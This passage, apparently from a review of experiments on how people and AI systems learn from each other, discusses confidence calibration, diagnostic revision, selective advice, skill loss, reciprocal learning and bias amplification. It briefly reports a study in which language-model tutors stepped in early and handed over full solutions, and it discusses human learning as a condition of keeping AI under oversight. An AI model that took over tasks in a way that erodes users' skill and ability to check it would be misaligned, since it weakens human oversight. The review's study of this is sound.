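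| Type of confidence score | When the AI was more likely right than wrong | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to allow for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well, but had much more trouble with the reversed scores. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people given reversed scores were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

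Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between v and what happened. In the overconfident group, average trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. With these averages, an answer given with 60% confidence seems about 70% likely to be right at the start and about 32% likely at the end. People who never mastered the reversed scores ended with a w close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the scores but not to read them backwards.

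The experiment made learning easy in some respects. The AI's confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Participants also found out whether the AI was right after every trial, unlike radiologists who dismiss a program's warning. Finally, the scores kept the same meaning throughout, whereas retraining a system can change what its scores mean.

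### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

A general-purpose assistant can be good at one task and poor at another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied whether people judge its ability at each task separately. They had 240 people do three tasks with the same simulated AI, which was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials, and the order of the tasks varied. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

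Beliefs carried over between tasks: for every ten points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. If poor grammar checking lowered someone's rating by 20 points, they would expect the AI to be about six points worse at planning travel before seeing it try. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. Participants didn't know that the researchers had set the three accuracies separately, and a system's performance on one task is often some evidence of how it will do on another.

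Within each task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70%, held as firmly as if they had already seen seven right answers out of ten. After one wrong answer, the estimate should fall to 7/11, or about 64%. A person who moved half as far would say 67%.

But few people behaved like this average person. Later in the year, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same trials in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change. The rest moved, on average, by about 95% of the Bayesian amount. Selecting only the estimates that moved favours large movements, so this figure doesn't prove that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn. People whose estimates didn't change may have learned nothing, rounded off a small change, or grown tired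 of moving a slider after every trial. Still, people who never changed an estimate in 30 trials finished about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else, although both groups had started about equally far off.

These beliefs affected how often people let the AI answer. They did so more often the more accurate they thought it was, and less often the more confident they were in themselves. In the experiment they saw the AI's answer whether or not they let it answer, so someone put off by its grammar could still discover that it was good with pictures. Outside the laboratory, a person who stops asking the AI doesn't see such evidence and no longer corrects the system.

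## Experiments on whether people revise their own judgement and learn from it

People who see that a system disagrees with them may also change their own answer. Abdel-Karim and colleagues looked for this in their 2020 experiment with a lung specialist, the first use of the contradiction matrix. The experiment was very small, but they recorded every change of mind.

### One specialist and 40 X-rays

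The researchers trained an image classifier on a public collection of chest X-rays. They asked the specialist to choose one of eight diagnoses for each of 20 X-rays. He then reviewed the same images with the classifier's diagnosis next to his own, and thought aloud as he decided whether to change his answer. In a second round, with new images, he also saw the probability the classifier assigned to each disease.

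| X-rays, out of 20 | Round 1, before and after seeing the classifier's answer | Round 2, before and after seeing its answer and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 → 4 | 1 → 5 |
| Only the classifier right | 10 → 8 | 11 → 7 |
| Only the specialist right | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Both wrong | 7 → 7 | 5 → 5 |
| Specialist's total | 3 → 5 (15% → 25%) | 4 → 8 (20% → 40%) |

His first scores were close to what guessing would produce, since a random choice among eight diagnoses is right on average for 2.5 images out of 20. Doctors normally have much more information than one low-resolution image, so the scores are weak evidence of his ability at work.

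In the first round, the specialist changed his diagnosis on seven images, for a net gain of two right answers. In the second, he changed it on 12, for a net gain of four. Many of the other changes probably replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. If he had copied the classifier, he would have been right on 12 images in each round.

He also wanted to point out features that the classifier seemed to have missed, on four images in the first round and five in the second. But he was right and the classifier wrong on only one image in the first round and three in the second, so at least five of the nine comments concerned images where his own diagnosis was wrong or the classifier's was right. The researchers never retrained the classifier, so the experiment can't show whether his comments would have improved it or made it worse.

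Abdel-Karim and colleagues picked images on which the classifier did well, so that the specialist wouldn't dismiss it immediately. It had failed on the test images of one disease, fibrosis, so they replaced these with images from the set they had used to tune it.

The gain was only two images larger in the second round, and the difference may be due to the probabilities, the different images or the specialist's extra practice. Nobody looked at the X-rays twice without the classifier's answer, so a second look alone could account for some of the changes. The specialist also took no later test without the classifier, so lasting learning was not measured.

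The paper also contains small inconsistencies. One table gives the specialist's final accuracy in the first round as 35%, although its cells add up to 25%. The share of second-round images that only the classifier got right is 50% in the text but 55% in the table. The paper lists nine diseases, although the experiment offered eight options, and it refers to "experts" although only one took part. The counts above come from the table cells.

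### Who reconsiders

The same group followed this up in 2023 by studying physicians who diagnosed X-rays with the help of a machine learning system. The researchers analysed what the physicians said as they worked, how well they did and how they answered a survey. Physicians who perceived a conflict with the system thought more critically and reflected more deeply, while those who perceived agreement tended to think less deeply. This supports the idea that disagreement prompts a second look and suggests that mistakes shared by the physician and the system are likely to go unnoticed. However, reflecting more deeply on one X-ray does not necessarily make a physician better at reading the next.

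Physicians who notice that AI advice conflicts with their own judgement may still handle the conflict badly. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) examined how 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians responded to AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some relied on their beliefs instead of the patient's data, or didn't search the available information thoroughly enough. To use the advice well, physicians had to monitor their own reasoning as well as the system's.

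### Justified revision and deference

After disagreeing with the system, a physician might look at an X-ray again, find a sign they had overlooked, and change the diagnosis. This is a justified revision, since the new diagnosis rests on evidence the physician has checked. Making the same change only because the system is usually right is deference. Deference can be sensible when the system is more accurate, but it gives the physician little practice in reading X-rays. The lung specialist seems to have made a justified revision at least once, when he remarked, "The system makes me aware of something here. I haven't seen this before."

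The final answer is the same in both cases, so researchers often look at how people respond to wrong advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed cases and then reviewed an AI agent's suggestions. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they corrected it 35.4% to 47.2% of the time, depending on the physician. They sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, but all five gained more correct diagnoses than they lost.

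People could make such a gain while accepting a lot of bad advice, so it doesn't prove that they can tell good advice from bad. Trattner cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct advice from an AI raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, while incorrect advice lowered it by about 15. If these effects stayed constant, advice would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15/(25 + 15)).

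Growing agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists' disagreement with a program that detects blood clots in the lungs fell sharply in the two years after its introduction, then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned to see clots they used to miss, learned which of the program's findings to trust, or stopped questioning it. Testing them on new scans without the program would help distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

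### Answering before seeing the advice

How well people judge advice depends partly on when they see it. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment in which some physicians saw the AI's advice together with the patient's information, some saw it only after making their own diagnosis, and others received no advice. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and those without advice were the least accurate. From what the physicians said while working, the researchers concluded that diagnosing first led them to study the patient's information more thoroughly and engage more with the AI's reasoning. The physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling correct from incorrect advice, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

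Better decisions of this kind may not lead to learning. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Participants who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than those who were only told whether their answers were right. Participants did learn when the AI explained the nutritional facts without recommending an answer, presumably because they still had to work out the answer themselves. People who answer first can compare their judgement with the AI's recommendation, but they can still adopt that recommendation without understanding it.

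Senior experts may also resent advice that arrives after they have made a decision. This concern motivates *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. The paper argues that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten the identity of experts whose standing depends on deciding for themselves. The result may then depend on whether a physician treats the contradiction as information or as a challenge.

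### Advice only when it is likely to help

A system that has a person's first answer can also use it to decide whether to give advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online workers. Each worker estimated how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to violate the terms of their pretrial release, for instance by missing a court date. After the worker gave a first estimate, a program decided whether to show them a risk algorithm's estimate, and the worker could then revise their own.

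Noti and Chen had trained the program on 6,250 earlier estimates to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person. In the experiment, it gave advice on 37% of cases, and it was right about whether to give advice 74% of the time. The table compares the group that received this advice with four others. The final score is one minus the squared error, averaged over cases, so a perfect score is 1. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

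| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's | Score of final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 |
| On random cases | 56.8% | 0.755 |
| Always | 58.0% | 0.770 |
| When the program predicted it would help | 62.5% | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 60.6% | 0.825 |

The last group shows the best that selective advice could achieve, since no real program could determine in advance which estimate would be more accurate.

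People gave their first estimates before seeing any advice on the case, so any improvement in them could be a sign of learning. The estimates improved over the session compared with the algorithm's estimates only in the two groups with well-chosen advice. They improved only weakly compared with what the defendants went on to do. Participants never found out what the defendants did, so the algorithm's estimates were their only feedback. The measure in the table also counts ties, so it can rise when people only learn which numbers the algorithm tends to give.

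Constant advice led people to imitate the algorithm. It never estimated a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice chose zero 10.5% of the time, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. People with selective advice still chose zero 11.0% of the time, and those estimates were also more accurate than their average. Constant advice therefore seems to have discouraged some of people's best estimates. A system that later learned from these people would be less likely to learn that some defendants posed almost no risk.

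People also adopted advice more readily when it was rarer. Those who received advice at random switched to the algorithm's exact estimate 68% of the time, compared with 31% for those who always received it. But the random group's final score was lower because it missed much of the advice that would have helped. People's willingness to follow a system is therefore a poor measure of how useful its advice has been.

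### Outcome feedback and explanations

Most experiments on AI advice give people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten studies gave any participants outcome feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't.

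For each study, Berger and colleagues calculated the synergy, which is how much better people and the AI did together than the better of the two did alone. They express it in standard deviations, and zero means that working together brought no advantage.

Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Synergy was then −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

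A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer convincing, while feedback lets people discover which explanations to trust. But studies with feedback may have differed from the others in ways that the re-analysis could not fully account for, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Jones and colleagues did vary feedback in their experiment with reliable and unreliable assistants, and it helped people learn which assistant to follow. Understanding the system better in this way can raise joint performance without making anyone better at the task alone. Synergy scores can't be used to separate these two kinds of improvement either, because they are measured while people still have the AI.

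### Working without the help afterwards

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured people's unaided skill before and after a period in which some of them could get AI help. The 124 participants, all with university degrees, solved puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. They first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, one group continued alone and two groups could ask a simulated AI for help. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request revealed the correct position of one object but deducted 0.1 or 0.18 points. Everyone then worked alone again.

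People who had asked for help at least once went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for everyone else. This is weak evidence of harm, because people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a fairer test.

| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
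| Gain in correct objects per minute, first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The gains are in the order expected if help hindered learning, but the gap between cheap help and no AI could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that people who had cheap help were slower afterwards, taking about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI while being no more accurate. All three groups improved, so help may have slowed learning but did not leave people worse than when they started.

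Wu and colleagues then estimated how each person's skill had changed and compared this with how they had spent the 20 minutes. People who worked longer before asking for help, or never asked, tended to improve more. One extra minute working alone was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. The number of requests was not detectably related to improvement once the researchers allowed for initial skill. This suggests that people can use help without losing the benefit of practice if they try the problem first. But more motivated people may both work longer alone and learn faster, and the uncertainty interval for the link between time alone and improvement only just excluded zero.

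The help in this experiment was always correct and gave part of the answer when participants asked for it. It never contradicted them, so the results apply more directly to people who hand over part of a task than to people who reconsider after a disagreement. Participants also saw the full solution after every puzzle, so any harm from the help arose despite good outcome feedback.

Trattner cites several studies with similar findings. In a randomised experiment, secondary school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse in an exam without it than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. Another experiment found a similar negative effect in programming. In a month-long study of people judging whether claims were true, discussions with an AI improved their judgements at the time, but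 their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. That study had no comparison group, so the fall may have had another cause.

There is less evidence that professionals lose skills they already had than that students learn less than they could have. Trattner cites an observational study that found signs of skill loss among doctors performing colonoscopies after they began using AI, but such a study can't rule out other changes over the same period as the cause.

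AI assistants tend to give help that replaces practice. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four language models acted as teachers while another model played a student solving problems. The teachers stepped in 90% of the time, on average after seeing the first 18% of the student's reasoning. They usually gave the complete solution, whereas people in the same role waited longer and gave more targeted hints. Because the student was simulated, the study is evidence of how the assistants behave but doesn't measure how much people learn from them.

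### A model of checking and retention

Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory*, published in October 2026, tries to explain why some help teaches people and other help doesn't. It covers people who see an AI assistant's verdict while judging whether evidence supports a claim, then read a correct explanation from another source. According to the theory, they learn mostly from checking the evidence themselves before reading the explanation. Checking counts even if they reach the wrong conclusion, but copying a correct verdict doesn't count as checking.

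The model starts with how reliable the assistant seems:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

ρ₀ is the reliability people were told to expect, κ is how many verdicts' worth of experience that statement counts for, and m is the number of correct verdicts out of the n they have seen. Suppose people hear that an assistant is right 80% of the time and give this the weight of ten verdicts. If its next 24 verdicts are all correct, its perceived reliability rises to (8 + 24)/34, or 94%.

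People become less likely to check a system's answers as they come to see it as more reliable, unless the task forces them to. For example, someone can simply copy a system's verdict that the evidence for a sports drink is insufficient. If they are also asked which change to the trial would alter that verdict, copying no longer works because the verdict doesn't include the answer.

The model then works out how well a person remembers the rule they practised, such as asking whether a trial studied the people the claim is about:

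strength of the rule = ln(e^β + Σ w × t^(−d))

β is the strength of the rule before practice, and the sum adds up what remains of each practice case after time t. The weight w is 1 if the person checked the evidence and a much smaller number, ε, if they only read the explanation. The decay rate d determines how quickly each contribution fades. With d fixed at 0.5 for illustration and time in days, a check contributes 0.5 after four days and 0.1 after 100. If ε is 0.2, an explanation read without a check contributes only 0.1 and 0.02. In the full model, a contribution fades faster if the rule was already strong at the time, so checks spread over several weeks last longer than the same number in one sitting.

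This leads to what Trattner calls the accuracy paradox, in which an assistant that is always right may teach people less than one they know can be wrong. Telling people that an assistant makes mistakes should improve their judgement months later, even if they never see it make one. This advantage should disappear when the task already requires people to check, because they would then do so whether or not they doubted the assistant.

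Trattner's predictions come from simulations, and Trattner has no data from people to test them. The simulated people checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, 40% when they had only heard that it made mistakes, and 57% when it actually made them. Ninety days later, those who had only heard about mistakes scored 2.4 percentage points higher than those who believed the assistant was always right. Those who had seen mistakes scored 3.6 points higher, and those whose task required checks scored 5.8 points higher. The direction of these results follows from the model's assumptions, and their size depends on the parameter values Trattner chose.

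The assumptions could be wrong. Beginners often learn well from reading worked examples, so ε may not be small for them, which would shrink the advantage of checking. Doubt may also make people check more thoroughly, in which case it would help even when the task requires a check. Trattner estimates that ruling out an effect of more than two points would take about 530 people per group. The puzzle results fit the general idea that people learn from their own attempts, but Wu and colleagues did not measure checks of this kind or test anyone months later.

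If the model is right, improving a system through corrections gives its users less practice, as in *Managing the Human Fallback*, because they have less reason to check it. Designers could counteract this by requiring users to check some cases. However, the model assumes that people get a correct explanation after every case, which few do at work.

### What expertise changes

People need some knowledge to check a system's answer, but those who already know a lot have less to gain from it. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which advice with a marked area on the X-ray improved the accuracy of physicians who were not radiologists, but did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy. The advice may have just made up for knowledge the other physicians lacked, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that they became better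 at reading X-rays without advice.

In an experiment described by the medical trade fair MEDICA, radiologists drew 690 outlines of brain tumours. Their performance improved when they worked with an accurate system and could decline with an inaccurate one that gave no explanations. Explanations improved what they learned and helped protect them from learning false information. Some physicians even learned from the mistakes of an inaccurate system that explained its output.

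## Studies that measured the person and the system together

In most experiments, only the person or only the system can change. Pesenti's participants corrected a face detector that never changed, and physicians who saw an AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis could not alter it. Researchers have to measure both the person and the system to find out whether both can learn in the same loop. The few studies that try to do this differ considerably in what they count as a change.

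### Experts and a classifier that learn in cycles

Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues (2023), in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, set out to design a system for sorting text messages in which the expert and the classifier both keep learning. Their approach, which they call reciprocal human-machine learning, draws on research into how people learn from each other. Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav (2023), in *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, cite both a theory of learning in pairs and Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying texts with a partner.

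In each learning cycle, the expert and the classifier exchange feedback on how to classify the messages, and each revises its representation of what matters for the task. The next cycle starts from the revised representations.

Suppose an expert is using a classifier to find professional hackers on a forum. The classifier flags a message because it names a password-cracking tool, but the expert can see that the writer is a beginner asking how to install the tool. The expert rejects the flag, and the tool's name then counts for less in the classifier. The classifier flags another message because of an abbreviation the expert doesn't know. The expert looks it up, finds that experienced sellers use it for stolen card data, and adds it to their own list of signs of a professional.

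The team built software called Fusion to support these cycles. According to Bar-Ilan University, where several of the researchers work, Fusion lets experts improve a classifier over repeated rounds, understand its decisions and add their own knowledge to it. The team developed it through two case studies of online forums, one about drug trafficking and one about hacker attacks. An early paper, *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues, 2021), reported that experts clearly improved the classifier over time, while expert and classifier both developed their knowledge of the categories. It also described capturing what the two had learned jointly as a challenge. Te'Eni and colleagues later ran two experiments to measure how both learned over eight cycles, and drew design principles from the results.

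Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, applied the method to 6,651 messages from a hackers' forum, which two cybersecurity experts classified with the software's help. Threat detection became more accurate over time. The experts also drew concept maps, diagrams of the ideas they used and how these relate. The maps improved too, and came to describe the capabilities, intent and behaviour that distinguish a professional hacker from an amateur. Lewinsky, Te'eni and colleagues (2024), from the same group, in *Detecting terrorist influencers using reciprocal human-machine learning*, applied the method to 6,000 posts from darknet forums.

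So both sides changed, but it is hard to tell how much of the change came from their exchange. Both of Cohen's experts used the software, and they would probably have learned something about hackers just from reading thousands of their messages. A better concept map shows that experts can describe the field more fully, but not that they would recognise more professionals in new messages without the classifier. Fusion was still under development during the two original case studies, so better software may account for part of the improvement.

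The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because forum users seldom confirm later that they were professional criminals, so any test has to rely heavily on expert judgement. If the experts who taught the classifier also supplied the standard it was tested against, a rise in accuracy would partly reflect a closer match to their own judgements.

### Learning as a condition of control

The group's later work treats human learning as a matter of safety as well as performance. *What it takes to control AI by design* (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control of a learning system only if they keep learning too. It proposes running such systems in two modes. In the stable mode, the system classifies messages under human oversight. In the adaptive mode, experts and the classifier learn from each other in repeated cycles, so that the experts' knowledge keeps up with changes in the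 system and in the messages.

*Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) argues that organisations shouldn't assign tasks to people or machines on performance alone, because the two learn differently. An organisation that did so would give the classifier every kind of message it sorts better than the experts do. The experts would then get no practice with those messages, and would find it harder to notice if the classifier started getting them wrong. Giving the experts some of these messages would keep them in practice, but they would spend time on messages the classifier could have handled alone.

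The argument fits the formal models in which people lose skills they stop using. But *What it takes to control AI by design* also states that its designs ensure effective human learning and give unbiased results. Case studies with a few experts can't support such a guarantee.

### Doctors who learned from labelled X-rays

A much larger experiment gives better evidence that both the person and the system can improve. In *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, Cha (2025) had 127 doctors each train their own image classifier, and randomly chose which doctors would learn from the system's stored examples. None were radiologists, and they averaged about three years of clinical experience. Sixty-two of them sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, while the other 65 told edema (fluid in the lungs) from pneumonia.

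Each doctor completed four rounds, and each round had three steps:

1. The doctor judged 20 test images without help.
2. The doctor looked at seven images from the system's training data for 12 seconds each. Doctors in the learning group saw the correct label with each image, while those in the control group saw only the image.
3. The doctor labelled 30 new images, and the classifier retrained with these labels added to its data.

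The learning group and the control group started out about equally accurate. The table shows how far ahead the learning group was in the last round, in standard deviations.

| Task | Doctors' own accuracy | Accuracy of the classifiers they trained |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Edema or pneumonia | 1.01 | 1.02 |

All four differences were statistically significant, though the 0.55 difference was only modestly so (p = 0.035). If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.77 puts the average doctor in the learning group ahead of about 78% of the control group. By the last test, doctors in the learning group had spent only a little over four minutes looking at 21 labelled images.

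Because Cha assigned the doctors at random and the classifiers differed only in the labels they received, the experiment can show cause and effect. Seeing correct labels made doctors more accurate, and their better labels made the classifiers more accurate. The doctors' scores also come from unaided tests, which few studies of this kind include. The control group also saw the same 20 test images in every round, so familiarity with the images doesn't explain the difference. Cha didn't test the doctors again after the session, so the experiment can't show whether their improvement lasted.

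However, the doctors learned from correct labels, and the procedure did not include showing them the classifier's predictions. They therefore never had to decide whether to override the system or reconsider their own judgement. In a system that has been learning from its users for months, many of the stored labels would come from those users, and some would be wrong. A doctor who studied those labels would learn earlier doctors' mistakes along with their knowledge. Cha's framework allows for labels from previous users, but the experiment didn't test this.

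Cha interprets the result as a "knowledge augmentation effect", in which people generalise from a few examples and return more knowledge than they received. Because teaching the doctors helped the classifier, Cha concludes that the doctors must have added something. Cha reasons that if everything they learned came from the classifier's training data, their new labels should contain nothing the classifier couldn't have learned already, so teaching them shouldn't help it.

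But the doctors also had years of medical training. A few labelled examples may simply have shown them how to apply what they already knew, for instance how marked a shadow had to be for it to be labelled abnormal in these collections. The classifier, a small neural network working with 64-by-64-pixel images, had no such background.

Cha then repeated the experiment with neural networks in place of the doctors. The simulated labellers became more accurate when they saw correct labels, but the classifiers they trained did not improve meaningfully. Cha takes this as a sign that the effect depends on human learning. It could also depend on the labeller's accuracy, since the simulated labellers stayed below about 70% on the easier task and 60% on the harder one, while the doctors did considerably better. A simulated labeller with as much prior knowledge as a doctor might have helped the classifier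 just as much.

### A robot that chooses when to insist

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) focuses on disagreement, which did not occur in Cha's experiment. A person and a robot called HERB carry a table through a door and have to agree on which way to turn it. The robot does better if it faces the door, because its forward sensor then covers the path ahead. Someone who doesn't know this may prefer to turn the table the other way. If the robot always follows that person, it will be stuck with the worse strategy, but if it never gives way, it may lose the person's trust.

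The robot's program treats the person's willingness to switch as an unknown probability, α. When the two push in different directions, the person adopts the robot's direction at the next step with probability α and otherwise sticks to their own. The program starts with five equally likely values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Each time the person refuses to switch, it multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

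If we ignore a small allowance for random moves, the probability that the person will never switch rises from 20% to 40% after one refusal and to 53% after a second. The expected chance of a switch at the next step falls from 50% to 25%, then to 17%. The robot keeps pushing towards the better strategy while a switch looks likely enough to justify the delay, and otherwise gives way to the person.

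The number of past steps the program uses also matters. In a pilot study with 30 people, it used only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping directions, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. When a person returned to their original direction, the program wrongly counted this as adapting to the robot, because the robot had just been pushing that way. The researchers fixed this by having the program use the last three steps.

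They then tested the robot online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn a simulated table and watched videos of the result. All of them had initially chosen the worse strategy. In two of the groups, with 46 people in total, people could keep that strategy. Of those with the mutually adaptive robot, 57% ended up using the better strategy, compared with 26% of those with a robot that learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. In a third group, the robot never gave way, so everyone had to switch to finish the task. People rated this robot less trustworthy than the adaptive one, although they were no less satisfied with the teamwork.

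The person and the robot both changed during the task, but neither learned much about carrying tables. The robot learned how stubborn its partner was, and its program already contained the better strategy. People changed their decisions, but the researchers didn't test whether people understood why the new strategy was better. The comparison also favours the adaptive robot, because the researchers designed it to change people's minds and designed the other robot to do what people wanted.

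Follow-up experiments suggest that some people learned that the robot would give way if they refused to switch. When 43 people did the table task twice, those who had refused the first time trusted the robot more afterwards, because it had given way to them. Yet only 13% of them switched the second time. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to switch in the table task, 79% refused again in the hallway. One of them explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." These people's accurate mental model of the robot made them less likely to benefit from its advice.

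The hallway task also shows that people will follow a robot even when its strategy is no better than theirs. The researchers asked each person which side they preferred, then set the robot's goal to conflict with that preference. In a separate test of this task with 65 people, 48% switched sides, a similar share to the table task. A method for steering people towards a better strategy can therefore also steer them towards an arbitrary one, so its benefit depends on whether the designers have correctly identified the better strategy.

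People may also have switched partly because the table couldn't move until the two agreed. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) extends the method to robots that a person steers from a distance. In that setup, only the robot's movements affect the task directly, so a disagreement doesn't have to stop the work, and the robot may have less information for inferring what the person wants.

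### When a system amplifies people's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that people and a system can also make each other worse. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. This small bias came mostly from the early trials and faded with practice.

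The researchers trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers. It labeled new sets of faces "sad" 65% of the time. The network could do the task well, since it reached 96% accuracy when they trained it on correct labels instead.

The bias grew because the labels were noisy. People had judged only 63% of the sets correctly, so the faces were a poor guide to the labels the network had to predict. If the faces gave no information about the label, the network could do no better than to always predict "sad", which would be right 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial labels. When they changed 3% of a set of correct labels to "sad", the network's bias was also 3 percentage points. When they assigned labels at random, with 53% of them "sad", the network called every set of faces sad.

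Another 50 people then did the task alone and chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. Next, they gave an answer to each new set, saw the network's answer, and decided whether to change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. The bias also spread to the answers they gave before seeing the network's, which were "sad" 51% of the time in the first block of 50 trials and 61% in the last.

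A parallel experiment replaced the network with people who had seen the original participants' answers. These people chose "sad" 55% of the time, so they didn't noticeably amplify the bias, and the participants who then saw their answers didn't become more biased. To find out whether this was because people's answers were less biased than the network's or because participants took them less seriously, Glickman and Sharot switched the labels. Participants chose "sad" 55% of the time in the last block when they believed that the network's answers came from a person, and about as often when they believed that people's answers came from an AI. Both the size of the bias in the answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore contributed to making participants more biased.

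The same process can make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right, again answering before they saw an algorithm's estimate. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With one that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by two points. The measured influence of the two algorithms was equal, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more, and people are unlikely to override a bias they haven't noticed they are picking up.

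Although Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, they didn't run a complete one. They trained the network once, on answers from people who had never seen its answers, and then showed its answers to other people without retraining it on their responses. The algorithms in the dots experiment followed fixed rules and didn't learn. The experiments show that a network can amplify people's bias and that people can adopt the amplified bias, but not that the bias would keep growing if the network were retrained on the new answers. The researchers also didn't test how long the bias lasts.

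*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes a similar argument about hiring. It cites experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly, and argues that such decisions end up in the data used to train later models. The experiments support the claim about people's decisions, while the claim about training data is an inference that is plausible where companies train on their own hiring records.

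Amplification is not inevitable when people and AI systems influence each other. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of people and AI systems revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups kept a better balance between diversity and creativity. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions in mixed networks ended up less polarised.

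### Why some pairs improve and others get worse

Cha's doctors and the people who judged faces went through similar processes with opposite results. In both experiments, people labelled images, a neural network learned from their labels, and people's unaided judgement changed after a short time. The main difference is that the doctors saw correct labels, so each round added some correct information from outside. In the face experiment, every answer the later participants saw came from a network that had learned from earlier participants' guesses and exaggerated what those guesses had in common.

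Here too, consistent errors did more harm than scattered ones. The labels were wrong 37% of the time, but it was their three-point tilt towards "sad" that the network amplified. Someone checking only the labels' accuracy would have had little reason to worry about that tilt.

As in the performative model of Sühr and colleagues, agreement between people and a system can't show that both have improved. People who answered "sad" more often would also have agreed with the biased network more often. Researchers could tell that both were getting worse only by checking against the known answers.

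The table-carrying experiments also had a known answer, and the robot already had it. This design suits a factory where engineers have already worked out the best way to do a job. It is much less suitable when either the person or the robot might be right, because the robot in these experiments could not discover that the person's strategy was better.

### Small samples and designers as evaluators

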